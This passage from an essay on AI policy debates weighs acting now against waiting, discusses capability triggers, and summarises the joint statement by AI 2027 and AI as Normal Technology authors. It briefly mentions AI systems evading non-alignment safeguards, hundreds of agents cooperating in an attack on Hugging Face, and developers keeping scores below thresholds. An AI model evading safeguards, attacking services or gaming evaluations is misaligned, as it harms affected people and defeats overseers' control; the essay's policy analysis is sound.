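But suppose the government does nothing while it waits, and learns the truth so late that strict limits then bring a loss of 80 instead of 20. The expected loss from waiting is then 25.4, so the government should have acted at once. Waiting is better only if the late loss is below 64.

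Opponents of waiting think AI may move fast enough to make this a real danger. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for keeping governments' options open, starts from a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did. It accepts that nobody knows which measures will be right, but warns that "delay carries its own risks". In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now". Görgen (2026) described it as full of urgency in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. Narayanan and Kapoor would act too, by building resilience while they gather evidence. The dispute is over whether governments should also restrict AI before they have that evidence.

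The camps could compromise on a trigger, agreeing now that strict limits will take effect if AI systems pass a stated test. Nobody could then reinterpret the result without breaking a promise. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor planned an early-warning system to show when AI agents reach the abilities needed for large effects in different fields. But a trigger would have to name something more definite than AGI, which they doubt people would recognise. A developer who knows the threshold could also keep a model's score just below it.

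The camps must also expect different results from the test. Researchers who met at CSET in July 2025 to look for strong disagreements about the near term were surprised to find none. If both sides expect the same things over the next few years, early results will not show which side is right about later years, much as forecasters' short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament did not show whose view of 2100 was better.

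### What both camps signed

That workshop led to a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people behind *AI 2027*. The researcher Nicholas Carlini organised the statement and wrote the first draft. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, the two sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They also agree that the result would not be normal if companies developed and deployed such systems within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed.

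Their policy agreements are more useful. All of them want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not give current systems power over life and death, such as control of nuclear weapons. They also agree that a secret burst of AI progress would be dangerous, though only *AI 2027* expects AI systems doing AI research to cause one.

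They still disagree about whether people can control AI that isn't fully aligned, because *AI 2027* predicts that safeguards other than alignment will fail as systems become superhuman. One claim they share in the statement, that AI would not be able to work on its own for long periods before strong AGI, is harder to maintain after hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face. The policies they agree on are mostly cheap, and the statement doesn't settle whether to restrict powerful models.

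The signatories promised to work on measures that could tell their two futures apart. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) took a step towards this in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* with the CRUX project (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* explains that such tests are more complex than ordinary benchmarks and can detect some of what those benchmarks miss. They may give better warning of new abilities, but not of how quickly organisations will adopt them.

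*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that the benefits of AI depend on people keeping meaningful control over their lives and on enough stability between rival powers to make that possible. Both camps could accept those aims and still choose different policies.

### Who counts as an expert?

The results of all these methods depend on whose models are used. Fisher and Severini think the debate depends on questions that may never be fully answerable, so they want philosophers of history, science and technology, as well as epistemologists and political theorists, to play a much larger part in it. They also blame universities for dismissing long-range questions about technology and leaving them to the industry.

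The best evidence offered for consulting outsiders is how earlier experts were chosen. Nick Bostrom's influential book *Superintelligence* (2014) relied on surveys of when human-level AI would arrive. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who made the surveys, and people who already took the subject seriously were probably more likely to reply. A philosopher of science might have asked what the surveys' average represented. Outsiders can also notice assumptions that insiders no longer state, as Nikon and Canon did in lithography.

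But adding new kinds of experts helps only if they bring knowledge or methods the others lack. A historian who has studied how factories adopted electricity can test a comparison AI researchers make in passing. A philosopher whose view of AI comes from the same few essays as everyone else's adds little new evidence. Breadth alone doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since the generalist superforecasters of 2022 underestimated AI's progress in mathematics even more than the specialists did.

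Fisher and Severini also put a heavy burden of proof on people who expect AGI to transform society. This is fair when applied to people who call the transformation inevitable. A government considering precautions needs much less proof, because in the example above even an 11% chance of superintelligence would justify spending on resilience. People who are confident that AGI won't transform society need arguments too.

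Widening the debate also risks treating every frame as equal. Theodore Modis's forecast of internet use was a reasonable application of his model in 2005, but use has since risen far above the level he predicted. Anyone who still presented that forecast as one of two respectable views would be ignoring the result. Simple averages have this fault, and Savage's rule is worse. With the original losses, the rule still selects resilience even if the evidence has cut the chance of superintelligence to one in a thousand, when doing nothing would have a much lower expected loss.

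The remedy is to weigh claims separately instead of accepting or rejecting whole frames. Modis's failure is evidence against fitting his kind of curve to new technologies, but it is little evidence about whether AI research will get harder. People who expected AI's test scores to stall in 2025 were wrong, so their forecasts of test scores now deserve less weight, but their doubts about how fast hospitals or courts will change should be judged on separate evidence.
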